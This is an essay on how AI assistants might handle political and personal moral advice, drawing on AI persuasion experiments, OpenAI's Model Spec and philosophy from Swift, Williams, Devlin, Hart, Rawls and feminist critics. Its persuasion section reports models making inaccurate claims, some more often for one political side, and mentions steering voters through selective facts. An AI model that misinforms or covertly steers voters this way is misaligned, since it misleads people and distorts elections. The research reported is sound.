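For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots had often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to have been written with AI. Rules about political opinions would not have prevented these errors, and a guide that compares candidates fairly is still useless to someone who can't vote for them.

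### How far a conversation moves a voter

In December 2025 the journals Science and Nature each published large experiments on whether talking to a model changes people's political views. The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

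Across all the conditions, the conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o was still there a month later. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
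| A conversation with GPT-4o in place of a 200-word message it had written | 2.9 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Models were less persuasive when told to recast an argument in moral terms than when simply told to be persuasive.

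The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why the models were more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive.

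In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved voters who had favoured the other side by around 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump, which may explain the smaller effects in the United States.

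In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the candidate on the right. This happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", according to a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai quoted in Nature Asia (2025). So a model could write equally long and polished cases for two candidates and still misinform one candidate's supporters more than the other's.

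*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. This makes the canvasser a weaker comparison for the father's case, since the assistant may be better at changing his mind, in addition to reaching far more people.

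OpenAI's rule on Candidate X forbids tailoring, which added less than half a point in these experiments, and allows general arguments full of facts, which account for most of the effect. The rule is therefore poorly suited to limiting how much a model changes voters' minds. It makes more sense as a way to stop campaigns from telling different voters different stories. But the experiments may understate what tailoring can do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models a person's initial view, the reasons for it and some demographic and political details, while an assistant with a year of someone's private conversations could draw on far more.

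The experiments also suggest how an assistant could steer voters without recommending a candidate. Giving eight facts in favour of one candidate and three in favour of the other might be enough, and that imbalance is harder to check for than an explicit recommendation.

But the researchers had told nearly all these models to persuade. An assistant that answers "Who should I vote for?" by describing both candidates has a different task, and the arguments for each might largely cancel out. Neither December study compared an answer that ended in a recommendation with the same answer without one, so they don't show how much a recommendation adds to the persuasive effect. The studies are much stronger evidence for banning secret instructions to favour a candidate than for having an assistant withhold its opinion when a voter asks for it.

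Participants also knew that the model would try to change their minds, and the researchers paid them to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political conversations otherwise. But a voter who asks an assistant for help is less on guard than someone who expects to hear one side. Researchers at MIT have started to study what chatbots told voters in the 2026 campaign. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, though one of them, Adam Berinsky, already advises voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

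### Answering someone who wants a name

Some voters will want a recommendation anyway. A nurse coming off a night shift has half an hour before the polls close and has never heard of either candidate for county judge, so she asks the assistant to just tell her who to pick.

An assistant could help her by relating facts about the candidates to her priorities, whereas an essay on the importance of making up her own mind would be no use to her. It could write: "Ortiz has been a judge for eleven years, and the local bar association rates her highly. Hale is a public defender who wants to jail fewer people before trial. If experience matters most to you, that favours Ortiz. If you think the county locks up too many people, that favours Hale. I found both names on the county's sample ballot, but I couldn't find Ortiz's view on pre-trial jail."

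She can read this in a few seconds, and it brings her close to choosing a candidate. It is like a very short voting advice application, except that the assistant chose the two topics, which she can correct by asking about others. She also learns which fact is missing, so she doesn't mistake Ortiz's silence for opposition.

If she replies that she cares about both and still wants a name, the assistant should decline to pick one. It knows nothing more about her values, so it would have to rely on its own weighing of experience against reform, and it would probably give the same name to everyone in the county who asked. Its influence would be greatest in a race like this one, where few people vote and most of them know little about the candidates. Velez points out that such voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office, so an assistant that refused to discuss the race would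 leave many of them guessing. But an assistant also has the fewest reliable sources on local races, and a mistake about Ortiz's record could mislead hundreds of voters before anyone corrected it.

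## Choosing a school or a job that raises a political question

A parent who thinks the state should abolish private schools may still have to decide whether to send a child to one. The choice belongs to the parent, but advising on it seems to require a view about private schools, which is a matter for voters. An assistant could avoid this difficulty if the answer to the political question did not settle the personal one.

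### Voting for a ban and paying the fees

The philosopher Adam Swift argues in *How Not to be a Hypocrite* (2003) that choosing a school often raises a political question. He began to think systematically about the problem when Harriet Harman, a senior Labour politician, sent her son to a selective school, according to TES's *A guide to the moral maze of education*. Later in 2003 another Labour MP, Diane Abbott, chose an expensive private school for her son after criticising colleagues for avoiding local schools. *Dianne Abbott is a hypocrite?* (Harry, 2003) recounts that she called her decision "indefensible". Swift defended her. In *How Not to Defend Private Schools*, he writes that people who would abolish private schools can consistently use one if the state schools open to them are inadequate.

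*The Morality of School Choice*, Swift's summary of the book, treats hypocrisy, policy and personal choice as separate questions. Swift argues that parents who would ban elite private schools are not necessarily hypocrites if they use one. He thinks the law should not allow such schools, but that while it does, some parents are justified in using them, though most of those who do are not.

His case for a ban starts from the fact that education is partly a competition. If one child's parents buy her a better chance of a university place, other children's chances get worse. He also thinks private schools harm state schools by drawing away motivated pupils and active parents. He thinks parents may favour their own children, but only in ways that people would accept if they didn't know whether they were rich or poor. Buying a head start fails this test, but reading bedtime stories passes even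 though it gives some children an advantage, because hardly anyone would want to live in a society that banned it.

A ban on private schools would apply to everyone, whereas one parent's refusal to pay leaves those schools open and the local school much as it was. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a private school would be worth 90 points to a boy and the local school 50, but that the local school would be worth 70 if nobody could opt out. If his father votes for abolition, he accepts a loss of 20 points for the boy, but if he uses the local school while other parents go private, the boy loses 40. Swift doesn't think the boy should have to bear the extra 20 just because other people won't vote for fair rules.

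Swift thinks, however, that parents should use the local school if it is good enough, even when a private one would be better. A school isn't good enough if the child would be bullied there, if it can't meet the child's special needs, or if it gives the child less than a fair chance of a decent life. Parents who do opt out are justified in buying only an adequate education. Swift doubts that any boy is so clever that he would go astray anywhere but Winchester, one of England's most famous private schools.

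The policy view therefore still bears on the personal choice, through the reasons behind it. A parent who wants a ban because private schools harm other children has a reason not to add to that harm, though a child's serious need can outweigh it. A parent who thinks that buying advantage is wrong in itself has no such exception, just as someone who thinks it is wrong to eat meat can't order a steak because steak is legal. (Mario Cuomo's position on abortion was the reverse of Swift's on schools, since he thought the act wrong but opposed a ban.)

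Swift points out that anyone can judge whether people act consistently with their beliefs without judging the beliefs themselves. An assistant can therefore tell a parent whether a choice fits her principles without saying whether private schools should exist.

People also argue in the other direction, from what politicians do to what the law should be. Some American conservatives who want vouchers for every family cite Democratic lawmakers who use private schools while opposing school choice. In response, Integrated Schools' *Yes, Some Democratic Lawmakers Are Hypocrites* (2026) concedes the hypocrisy but denies that it shows vouchers work. On Swift's argument, even the charge of hypocrisy needs more evidence, because whether it is fair depends on why the lawmakers object to school choice and what their local schools are like.

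### How much a parent owes other people's children

Some philosophers who share Swift's politics think he excuses parents too easily. In *School choice and the burdens of justice*, Clayton and Stevens (2004) imagine a man called Ron, whose family has less than it would have in a just society. For his children's sake, he accepts stolen goods, knowing that they were taken from families who suffer more injustice than his own. They compare this to sending a child to private school, because parents who can afford the fees are rarely the worst off, and their leaving state schools makes things worse for children who are. The comparison fits the competition for university places better than the loss of a classmate, since nobody has a right to another child's company.

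They also object to the idea that people need only do their fair share. If 50 children are in danger at sea and four of the five adults on the beach refuse to help, the fifth shouldn't stop after pushing the boat a few yards just because that was a fair share of the work. The argument is less convincing for schools, because the adult with the boat might save the children, whereas one family that stays in a poor school brings a just system hardly any closer.

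Their argument from solidarity fits the case better. Trade unionists turn down private deals that would undercut the group, and Clayton and Stevens think parents have a similar duty if enough others are also willing to refuse. Refusing openly also assures the others that the parent is sincere. So whether the duty applies depends partly on what other local parents are doing, which an adviser can ask about. Clayton and Stevens don't say how bad a school a parent must accept.

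The disagreement is partly about whether people who want a more equal society can leave equality to the law and live as they like in the meantime. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pressed egalitarians on this question for years, and he thought they could not. In lectures published in 1992, he examined the argument that talented people need high pay to work hard, and that their extra work helps the poor. This argument sounds much worse when a talented person makes it to a poor one than when an economist makes it, because the talented person is choosing to work less without the money.

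Clayton and Stevens apply Cohen's test to schools. A mother might have to tell a neighbour who can't afford private school fees, "I'm taking my daughter out, and your son's school will be a little worse for it." The neighbour will probably understand if she can add that other pupils keep beating her daughter up, but he may not if she can add only that the private school gets more pupils into Oxford. The test works only on people who accept equality as an aim, though. A parent who thinks families may spend their money as they please could say the same thing without embarrassment.

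Cohen allowed even egalitarians some room to pursue their own interests. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he took seriously several of the reasons that well-off egalitarians give for keeping their money, including that one person's gift would change very little. Swift's disagreement with Clayton and Stevens is also about how much room people should have to pursue their own interests.

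Merry (2023), in *Caught in a school choice quandary*, finds fault with both sides. He expects educated parents to excuse themselves by setting a high standard for an "adequate" school, but he also thinks that a parent who accepts an inadequate school out of solidarity may be neglecting the child. He also doubts that the choice matters as much as either side assumes. Many secondary schools group pupils by ability, so advantaged children may hardly mix with the others, and research has long found that family background explains more of the differences in children's results than schools do. This evidence weakens the case for staying as well as the case for paying for a private school, which may do less for the child than the parent hopes.

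### George and the weapons laboratory

A job can raise the same difficulty. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job at a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the older man replies that it will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will probably do the work faster. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

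If only consequences count, George should clearly accept the job, because his family gains and the weapons progress more slowly. Williams doubted this answer. He objected that it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself. It also treats George's opposition to the weapons as one more preference to weigh, although he has built part of his life around it. If he dropped that opposition whenever the consequences favored doing so, it would hardly be a commitment. Williams thought that deciding this way threatened George's integrity, because his actions would no longer come from his own convictions.

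A utilitarian can reply that George's guilt also counts among the consequences. This misses part of the objection, since George refuses because he thinks the work is wrong, not to avoid feeling bad. A better reply is that we can't tell from someone's integrity whether their commitments are good, since the keener chemist also has integrity if he sincerely believes in the weapons.

So the example doesn't prove that George should turn the job down. It does show that an adviser who knows the salary, the state of the family and the likely effect on the research still doesn't know enough. "I'm against these weapons" could express several different commitments:

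| What George means | What follows about the job |
| --- | --- |
| "I won't help to make them." | He should refuse, even if a keener chemist takes his place. |
| "There should be as few of them as possible." | He may have reason to accept, if he really could slow the work down. |
| "I don't like them, but I've never thought hard about it." | His family's needs will probably decide the matter. |

An assistant that heard only that George opposed the research might advise him to refuse, when his own aim could favour accepting. It should also ask how the older chemist knows what the rival would do, and whether George could work slowly for long without losing the job. His wife's view matters too, since she has been keeping the family. None of these questions requires the assistant to say whether a country should have chemical weapons. (Treaties have since banned both kinds, so a similar laboratory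 today would more likely be working on protection against them.)

### Moral comments nobody asked for

George raises the ethics himself, but many people ask for practical help with a choice without mentioning that others consider it wrong. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives two examples of such choices, and in both a moralising answer breaks its rules.

In the example about adopting a dog or going to a breeder, the approved answer begins with the moral point that adoption can save a life, but leaves the choice open. The forbidden answer makes similar points but favours adoption. OpenAI evidently lets the model mention moral reasons, as long as it doesn't use them to rank the options for the user.

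But the approved answer discusses only "reputable" breeders and omits the forbidden answer's point that some commercial breeders run puppy mills. This omission matters even to someone with good reasons to want a particular breed, because a buyer who has never heard of puppy mills could end up paying one. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI counts selective omission as a form of steering. The model could solve this by advising buyers to visit the breeder, ask to see the puppy with its mother, and walk away if the seller makes excuses. It wouldn't need to say whether other countries should follow England, which in 2020 stopped pet shops from selling puppies they hadn't bred.

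The other example is a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer mentions heavy regulation and a competitive market, then gives the plan. The forbidden answer starts with ethical questions for the user to consider. Leaving out the ethics is easier to defend here than it would be with the dog, because the founder has asked for a plan and surely knows that smoking kills, whereas the dog owner asks which option is better, so moral reasons are part of the answer. A competent plan will deal with the harm anyway, in its sections on health warnings, advertising bans and lawsuits.

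Still, silence isn't neutral in its effects, because good help makes the company slightly more likely to succeed, and its future customers have no say in the conversation. OpenAI repeated the example in March 2026 to illustrate intellectual freedom and not judging the user. It also wrote that if its models obeyed instructions according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason not to refuse, but a weaker reason to forbid one sentence about addiction, since the founder would still be free to carry on.

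A stronger reason for silence is that a model would otherwise have to choose which businesses to comment on. Tobacco, meat, oil, alcohol, gambling and guns all have many critics. If a model commented on guns but not on alcohol, it would be taking a political position, and if it commented on everything, people would stop reading the comments. Similarly, a model that mentioned inequality to parents who pay school fees, but not to parents who buy an expensive house near a good state school, would be singling out one way of buying an advantage.

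OpenAI doesn't object to every unasked comment. In another example, a user who is fed up with missing promotions wants a resignation letter and plans to quit the next day. The approved answer reminds the user of an earlier goal, saving for a home, and suggests other paths. Simply writing the letter counts as a violation. The concern comes from what the user has said, whereas the ethical questions about tobacco come from outside. (The approved answer puts off writing the letter, which seems heavy-handed. The model could have written it and added the reminder in a sentence.)

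This distinction is sensible, but OpenAI blurs it. In the same section as the tobacco example, it tells models to assume users have a weak preference for kindness and "the general flourishing of humanity", unless evidence suggests otherwise. A model could easily use that assumption to justify a remark about lung cancer. OpenAI says the assumption must never override a user's instructions, but adding a remark wouldn't override them.

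An assistant should volunteer a moral point only when the user, given their own values, would probably want to hear it. Such points include facts the user may not know, such as how puppy mills operate, and conflicts with something the user has said. If someone who spent last month writing leaflets against the arms trade asks for help applying to a missile manufacturer, the assistant can mention the leaflets once and then help with the application.

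### Starting from the parent's own view

Merry's article centres on Lakshmi, a fictional mother whose case is a good test of how an assistant might advise on schools. She opposes expensive private schools and teaches at a comprehensive, a state school that takes pupils of all abilities, in a city in the English Midlands. Five friends give her conflicting advice about where to send her ten-year-old son. One blames the system and thinks she is allowed to do what is best for him, while another replies that other people's behaviour doesn't excuse hers. Lakshmi chooses the private school, saying she wants one that is "not merely adequate" and gives him a good chance of getting into a selective university.

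If she had asked an assistant first, it could have separated her view of what the law should be from her question about her son. It would accept that view for the purposes of the conversation, without endorsing or disputing it, and then work out what follows from it in her circumstances. It would need to know why she holds the view, because someone who objects to unfair advantage has a different problem from someone who objects to religious schools. It might then write:

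"I'll take as given your view that private schools should be abolished because they give some children an unfair start. On that view, you'd need a reason to think the local school would fail your son, and you haven't given me one. Would he be bullied there, or stuck in classes where he can't learn? If the school is good enough and you mainly want to improve his odds of getting into a top university, you'd be buying the kind of advantage you object to. Some people who share your view would ask you to accept the local school even if it weren't good enough, and others think that's too much to expect of a parent. You might still put him first, but I don't think your principle supports it."

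This advice is directive but conditional. Lakshmi would probably prefer to hear that her principle allows the private school, so the advice isn't sycophantic. She can reject the advice by disputing the facts about the local school, or by deciding that she doesn't hold the principle as firmly as she thought. The sentence about people who share her view is necessary because the advice otherwise uses Swift's standard, which Clayton and Stevens consider too lenient. An assistant that left that sentence out would settle a dispute among egalitarians without telling her.

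The assistant should do the same for a father who thinks parents may buy whatever schooling they can afford. His principle doesn't count against the private school, so the assistant would advise him on his son's needs, the journey and the fees, on which British parents have paid 20% tax since January 2025. He and Lakshmi might get opposite recommendations about the same two schools, which is fair if the assistant is equally willing to tell each of them that a plan doesn't fit their principles.

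A parent who asks "Should I send my daughter to a private school?" without mentioning politics is in much the same position as the dog owner. The effect on other children could matter, so the assistant can mention it briefly among other considerations and ask what she thinks. If she asks which of two private schools would suit a shy child, she has already decided on private school, and the assistant should answer the question she asked.

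If a parent assumes that private schools always get better results from the same child, the assistant should correct this before advising, as it should with other false beliefs. It also shouldn't help a parent find a school without black pupils, though it could still compare the local schools on teaching, distance and cost. OpenAI takes a similar approach when a user wants an advertisement for a roommate that excludes white people. The model writes the advertisement but leaves out the exclusion.

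## Is the line between personal and public a principled one?

An adviser can separate Lakshmi's choice of school from the policy question behind it. But answering the first and holding back on the second is justified only if the two differ in a way that matters morally. Most attempts to find such a difference began as arguments about the limits of law, long before AI assistants existed.

### Private morality and the law

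Parliament made homosexual acts between men illegal in 1885, and by 1954 more than a thousand men a year were going to prison for them, according to the UK Parliament's *Wolfenden Report*. That year the government appointed a committee under John Wolfenden to review the law on homosexuality and prostitution. In September 1957 it recommended legalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. Its argument went roughly like this:

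1. The criminal law exists to preserve public order and decency, and to protect people from offence, injury, exploitation and corruption.
2. Some private acts between consenting adults do no such harm, even if they are immoral.
3. The law should therefore leave those acts alone.

In 1957, the Wolfenden committee wrote that there must be a realm of private morality that is "not the law's business", and added that it was not condoning private immorality. A priest or a friend could still tell a man what they thought of his conduct. John Stuart Mill had drawn the same distinction a century earlier in *On Liberty*, where he allowed people to reason with someone about his own good, or entreat him, but not to compel him.

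The argument is therefore compatible with frank personal advice, but it is no reason for silence about policy, since the committee was itself giving an opinion on what the law should be.

Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked the committee's reasoning in a 1959 lecture. *HUL 360*, a set of course readings (Burra, 2018), reprints the lecture with part of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's reply. Devlin argued that people form a society partly by sharing ideas about how to live, and that the society falls apart without those ideas. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law against treason. He compared morality to a road where a householder needs to stop a van outside the door and the public needs to get past. Courts balance these claims without dividing the road into private and public strips.

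Devlin's main evidence was the law on consent. Someone who kills at the victim's request, in private, is no danger to anybody else, but the law still treats the killing as murder. Devlin thought the only explanation was that the law enforces a moral principle, the sanctity of life.

Hart replied that the law might instead be protecting people from themselves, since they can agree to things in a passing mood or under pressure. He also found no evidence that private departures from accepted sexual morality destroy societies. *Taking Law Seriously* describes his distinction between Devlin's "moderate thesis", that a society may enforce its morality to survive, and an "extreme thesis", that enforcement is valuable even when nothing threatens the society. Hart thought the moderate thesis needed evidence that Devlin hadn't supplied.

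Devlin answered that he had claimed only that immorality was capable of threatening society. This claim is much easier to defend, but it is also true of nearly any change in moral opinion. Parliament legalised private homosexual acts between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and English society did not disintegrate.

Hart had the stronger argument, but his reply to Devlin doesn't draw a clear boundary around private life. If the law may protect people from their own choices, it can regulate much of what they do at home. Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, also notes a recent revival of the view that the law may enforce morality as such.

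Another of Hart's distinctions, between positive and critical morality, is more useful to an assistant's developer. Positive morality is the set of moral rules a group accepts, and critical morality is the set of principles anyone can use to criticise those rules. Some societies condemned and punished association between people of different races, and Hart pointed out that popular support didn't settle whether this was right. A developer that treats a question as contested only because many people currently disagree about it is relying on positive morality alone.

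### Whom public reason binds

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave a different argument for restraint. His idea of public reason concerns the reasons that citizens owe one another when they make laws. The argument in Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, has four steps:

1. In a free society, reasonable people will always disagree about religion and about what makes a life good.
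2. Laws on fundamental questions bind all of them, whatever they believe.
3. Making such laws is legitimate only if there are reasons for them that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept.
4. Those who make the laws should therefore justify them by shared political values, such as equal liberty, and not by a religion or philosophy alone.

The requirement binds judges most strictly, but it also applies to legislators, other officials, and candidates and their campaign managers. Ordinary citizens should imagine they are legislators and ask which laws they could justify in this way. First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason* quotes an earlier book in which Rawls applied the same standard to how people vote on fundamental questions. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech.

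Rawls limited the requirement of public reason to the constitution and matters of basic justice, such as religious freedom and the distribution of wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* reports the objection that this limit is hard to draw, since almost everything a government does affects someone's rights or resources.

Rawls's requirement of public reason does not apply to a private adviser. He exempted media of any kind and what he called the background culture, which includes churches, universities and clubs. A company's product that people consult at home is more like a newspaper than a supreme court. If a judge asks an assistant to help draft a ruling, the requirement applies to the judge, and a good assistant would suggest reasons that suit a court.

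The exemption is open to some doubt. Rawls described the background culture as many diverse associations, with no single idea guiding them all. If a few assistants become the main way people learn about politics, as Stray expects, that description will fit less well.

Even if public reason did bind an assistant, it would limit the reasons the assistant could give for a verdict without requiring it to stay silent. When the US Supreme Court considered assisted suicide in 1997, Rawls and five other philosophers urged it to recognise a dying patient's right to a doctor's help. An assistant could follow public reason and still say that assisted dying should be legal.

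Public reason supports an assistant's reticence more strongly where shared values don't settle a question. Critics cite abortion as an example, because the answer seems to depend on what makes something a person. Rawls's defenders reply that several answers may be reasonable and that citizens can choose among them by a fair procedure, such as a vote. An assistant that withheld its own view would leave that choice to the voters.

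Rawls also described a form of argument he called conjecture. The speaker starts from what she takes to be someone else's beliefs, says openly that she isn't asserting them, and tries to show that they can support a reasonable view of political justice. An assistant does something similar when it takes Lakshmi's opposition to private schools as given. Rawls insisted that conjecture be sincere and not manipulative, which is a good condition for advice too.

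### Advice to one person and rules for everyone

People who defend the line in ordinary conversation usually appeal to authority over the decision:

1. Nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority.
2. Someone who seeks advice on her own decision keeps her authority over it, because she can ignore the advice.
3. A policy binds people who never sought the adviser's opinion and can't ignore the result.
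4. An adviser may therefore recommend a personal choice but should hold back on policy.

The first premise comes from the tradition of public reason, and the next two are plainly true. But the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because a user can ignore an opinion about a policy too. If the argument worked as it stands, newspaper columnists and neighbours would also have to keep quiet about politics.

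A better version concerns the risk of bad advice. The daughter who asks about the care home accepts that the assistant may be wrong. If an assistant's bad advice shifts a hundred thousand votes, everyone who has to live under the resulting law bears a risk they never accepted. This difference is real, but it depends on how many people the assistant reaches, and it is a better reason for extra care than for complete silence. The difference is also only partial, because the daughter's mother didn't accept the risk either.

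### Power at home

Feminist writers object that private life was never separate from politics. In February 1969 Carol Hanisch, a civil-rights organiser in the American South, wrote a memo defending women's discussion groups against colleagues who dismissed them as therapy. Her critics thought each woman should settle housework with her own man. In the groups, women took turns answering questions such as what happens to a relationship when the man earns more. *The Personal Is Political* (Hanisch, 1970) reported that "personal problems are political problems", and Hanisch later explained that "political" referred to power, not elections.

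The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon made the harsher charge that a right to privacy protects men's power over women. In a passage quoted by Ruth Gavison, she writes that feminism "has had to explode the private". In *Reflections on Sex Equality Under Law* (1991), MacKinnon adds that no woman had a say in designing the legal institutions under which everyone lives. In *Reviving the Public/Private Distinction in Feminist Theorizing* (1999), Higgins cites an 1868 North Carolina judgment as an early example of the problem. The court chose to leave a husband's "trifling violence" unpunished rather than expose domestic life to public view.

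The court had made a choice about the family while appearing to stay out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Reproduction and the Family* argues more generally that, because laws create and support marriage, a state can choose how to intervene in families but not whether to.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin showed in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) how this works over a lifetime. A woman who expects to do most of the childcare may choose a flexible job that pays less. When someone in the family needs care, the household then loses the least income if she stops work, and she may then be unable to afford to leave her husband. Each decision can seem sensible to the couple when they make it.

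The daughter with the care-home question may be in the same position. Perhaps she has a brother whom nobody in the family expects to give up his job. An adviser who asks her only to weigh her job against caring for her mother has accepted an arrangement produced by wages, custom and how the state pays for care.

However, even when power shapes a decision, that doesn't give anyone else the right to make it. Higgins finds that most feminists, including the strongest critics of the public-private line, still want to protect a woman's authority over her own decisions. *Must Privacy and Sexual Equality Conflict?* notes that many feminists saw *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 judgment that established an American right to abortion, as a sign that privacy could serve their aims.

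Rawls accepted part of the criticism. He denied that any private space is exempt from justice, and he thought it "intolerably unjust" that a husband could leave a marriage with all his earning power. But he didn't want the state to dictate how couples share the housework, as long as an unequal division was voluntary. In *Justice & Gender*, Okin argues that his theory can't fully include women unless its principles apply directly inside families, which Rawls resisted.

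The feminist criticism should change what an adviser says to the daughter, even though the decision is still hers. A good adviser would ask what her brother is doing and tell her about carers' leave and any benefits she could claim. None of this requires an opinion on how the state should fund care. Hanisch might have thought this advice far too little, since she wrote in 1969 that there were no personal solutions, only collective ones. But in 2006 she accepted that individual struggle sometimes gets women something, and that it may be the best they can do when the movement is weak.

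### The same advice given to millions

Devlin said that a man who gets drunk every night at home may harm only himself, but asked what sort of society it would be if a quarter or half of the population did the same. He used the example to argue for the law's right to intervene. It also raises a difficulty for the view that an assistant's reach is a problem only when the assistant talks about politics.

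Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a million people in one country ask an assistant each year whether to move a parent into a care home, and that its advice makes them five percentage points more likely to do it. Then 50,000 more parents move every year. The government has to fund more places, and daughters who keep a parent at home begin to look odd. The assistant has changed a social norm and the country's budget without giving an opinion on social care, and without meeting the opposition that a campaign for the same change would have met.

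One good defence of the line is that a policy question has the same answer whoever asks it. If euthanasia should be legal in a country, that is true whether the user is a nurse or a bishop, so an assistant that shared its opinion would push every user towards the same view. The answer to "Should I move my mother into a care home?" depends on the family. Good advice would lead some people to move their mother and others not to, so it would have less effect on the overall pattern of decisions.

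This defence works only if the advice varies with the person. It may not, since the Dutch chatbots sent voters with very different views to the same two parties. Developers could test for this by giving a model the same dilemma with many different families and counting how often it recommends each option. A lopsided count would give them a reason to examine the advice on that dilemma, but it wouldn't prove the advice was bad, since most of the invented families might need a care home.

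A law is also backed by force, so people can go to prison for breaking it but not for merely defying a social norm. Hart thought legal coercion always needs special justification, because both the punishment and the fear of it do harm. A mistaken law is therefore often worse than a mistaken custom, but not always. Mill feared the pressure of public opinion enough to apply his principle of liberty to society as well as to the state.

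Holding back advice also has effects at this scale. If a model almost never tells anyone to leave a partner, as van Nuenen's results suggest is true of some small models, some people will stay longer than they would have with a franker adviser. So scale is a reason for developers to measure the effects of everything their assistants do, including holding back, and not just the effects of giving opinions about policy.

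### When a verdict on an act implies one on the law

Saying that abortion is morally wrong can sound like support for a ban. If other moral judgments about personal choices also reveal a view of the law, an adviser can't give them and stay neutral on policy.

Strictly, a moral judgment doesn't settle what the law should be without a further premise about what laws are for, as Cuomo insisted. Even Devlin agreed, since he thought adultery could damage society as much as bigamy but that a law against it would be too hard to enforce. He quoted African elders who could order a man to divide his crops with his family, but had "not power to make you behave like an upright man".

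How much moral advice suggests about the law depends on the reason given for it. "Don't help your father to die now, because his depression may lift" concerns one man's illness, and people on both sides of the debate could agree with it. "Don't help him, because taking a life is always wrong" applies to every family and gives the listener a strong reason to support a ban. An adviser can therefore ask whether the reason would apply to everyone who might do the same thing. If it would, the advice is close to a policy opinion even if it never mentions the law.

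### Four other places to draw the line

If the line between personal and public doesn't fully justify treating the two differently, another distinction might. An assistant could withhold its opinion when the values are contested, or when other people bear the effects. It could give an opinion only when the user asks for one. Or it could share conclusions that follow from the user's values and withhold conclusions that depend on its own values. The table applies each rule separately to the cases from earlier sections.

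| Case | Are the values contested? | Who bears the effects? | Did the user ask for an opinion? | Whose values does the advice use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving a husband who times her shopping | Advise: few people defend such control | Unclear: he and any children bear some of them | Advise if she asks | Advise: she wants to be safe and free |
| Legalising euthanasia | Hold back | Hold back | Give a verdict on request | Say which law fits her values, but not which is right |
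| Ending a pregnancy | Hold back | Unclear: people dispute whether the embryo counts | Advise if she asks | Reason from her values, and stop where she hasn't weighed them |
| Requesting an assisted death | Hold back | Advise: most of them fall on her | Advise if she asks, even to die | Advise, even to die, if her values favour it |
| Choosing a candidate | Hold back | Hold back | Name one on request | Compare the candidates on her priorities |
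| Choosing a private school | Hold back | Hold back: other pupils may lose | Advise if she asks | Advise from her view of such schools |
| Taking the weapons job | Hold back | Hold back: the weapons could kill people | Advise if he asks | Advise once he explains his objection |
| Where the rule fails | It denies help with the hardest private choices | Almost every choice affects someone | It would end reticence on policy | A user's values can be cruel, unsettled or borrowed |

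An assistant that withholds its opinion on contested values can answer questions about laws sensibly, with a plain answer on drunk driving and a balanced one on euthanasia. The same rule works badly for personal decisions. These are often hard because the person could weigh the values either way, so the assistant would withhold its opinion from most of the people who want one.

The rule about effects goes back to Mill, who let society interfere with people only to prevent harm to others. His critics asked whether any act affects nobody else, and the rule has the same problem, since even a break-up affects the person left behind. Applying it to abortion requires first deciding whether the embryo is one of those others, which is the main thing people disagree about. Mill also treated harm to others as a reason to step in, and for an adviser it is often a reason to speak. An assistant that stayed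 silent whenever someone else might suffer would have nothing to say to a father who plans to die on Friday and hasn't told his nine-year-old.

An assistant that gives moral opinions only when asked avoids much unwanted moralising, such as the lecture to the tobacco company's founder. But many people ask what an assistant thinks of euthanasia, and under this rule it would give all of them its opinion. The rule would also keep it from warning a woman who asks only for help apologising to the husband who times her shopping. A request is a good reason for the assistant to be franker, but it can't be the only test.

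Reasoning from the user's values works best in these cases. It lets the assistant be direct with Lakshmi and George, and help a voter without choosing for her. It also explains much of what seemed right about the line between personal and public. One person's values can usually do much to settle a personal decision, whereas a law has to serve people with different values.

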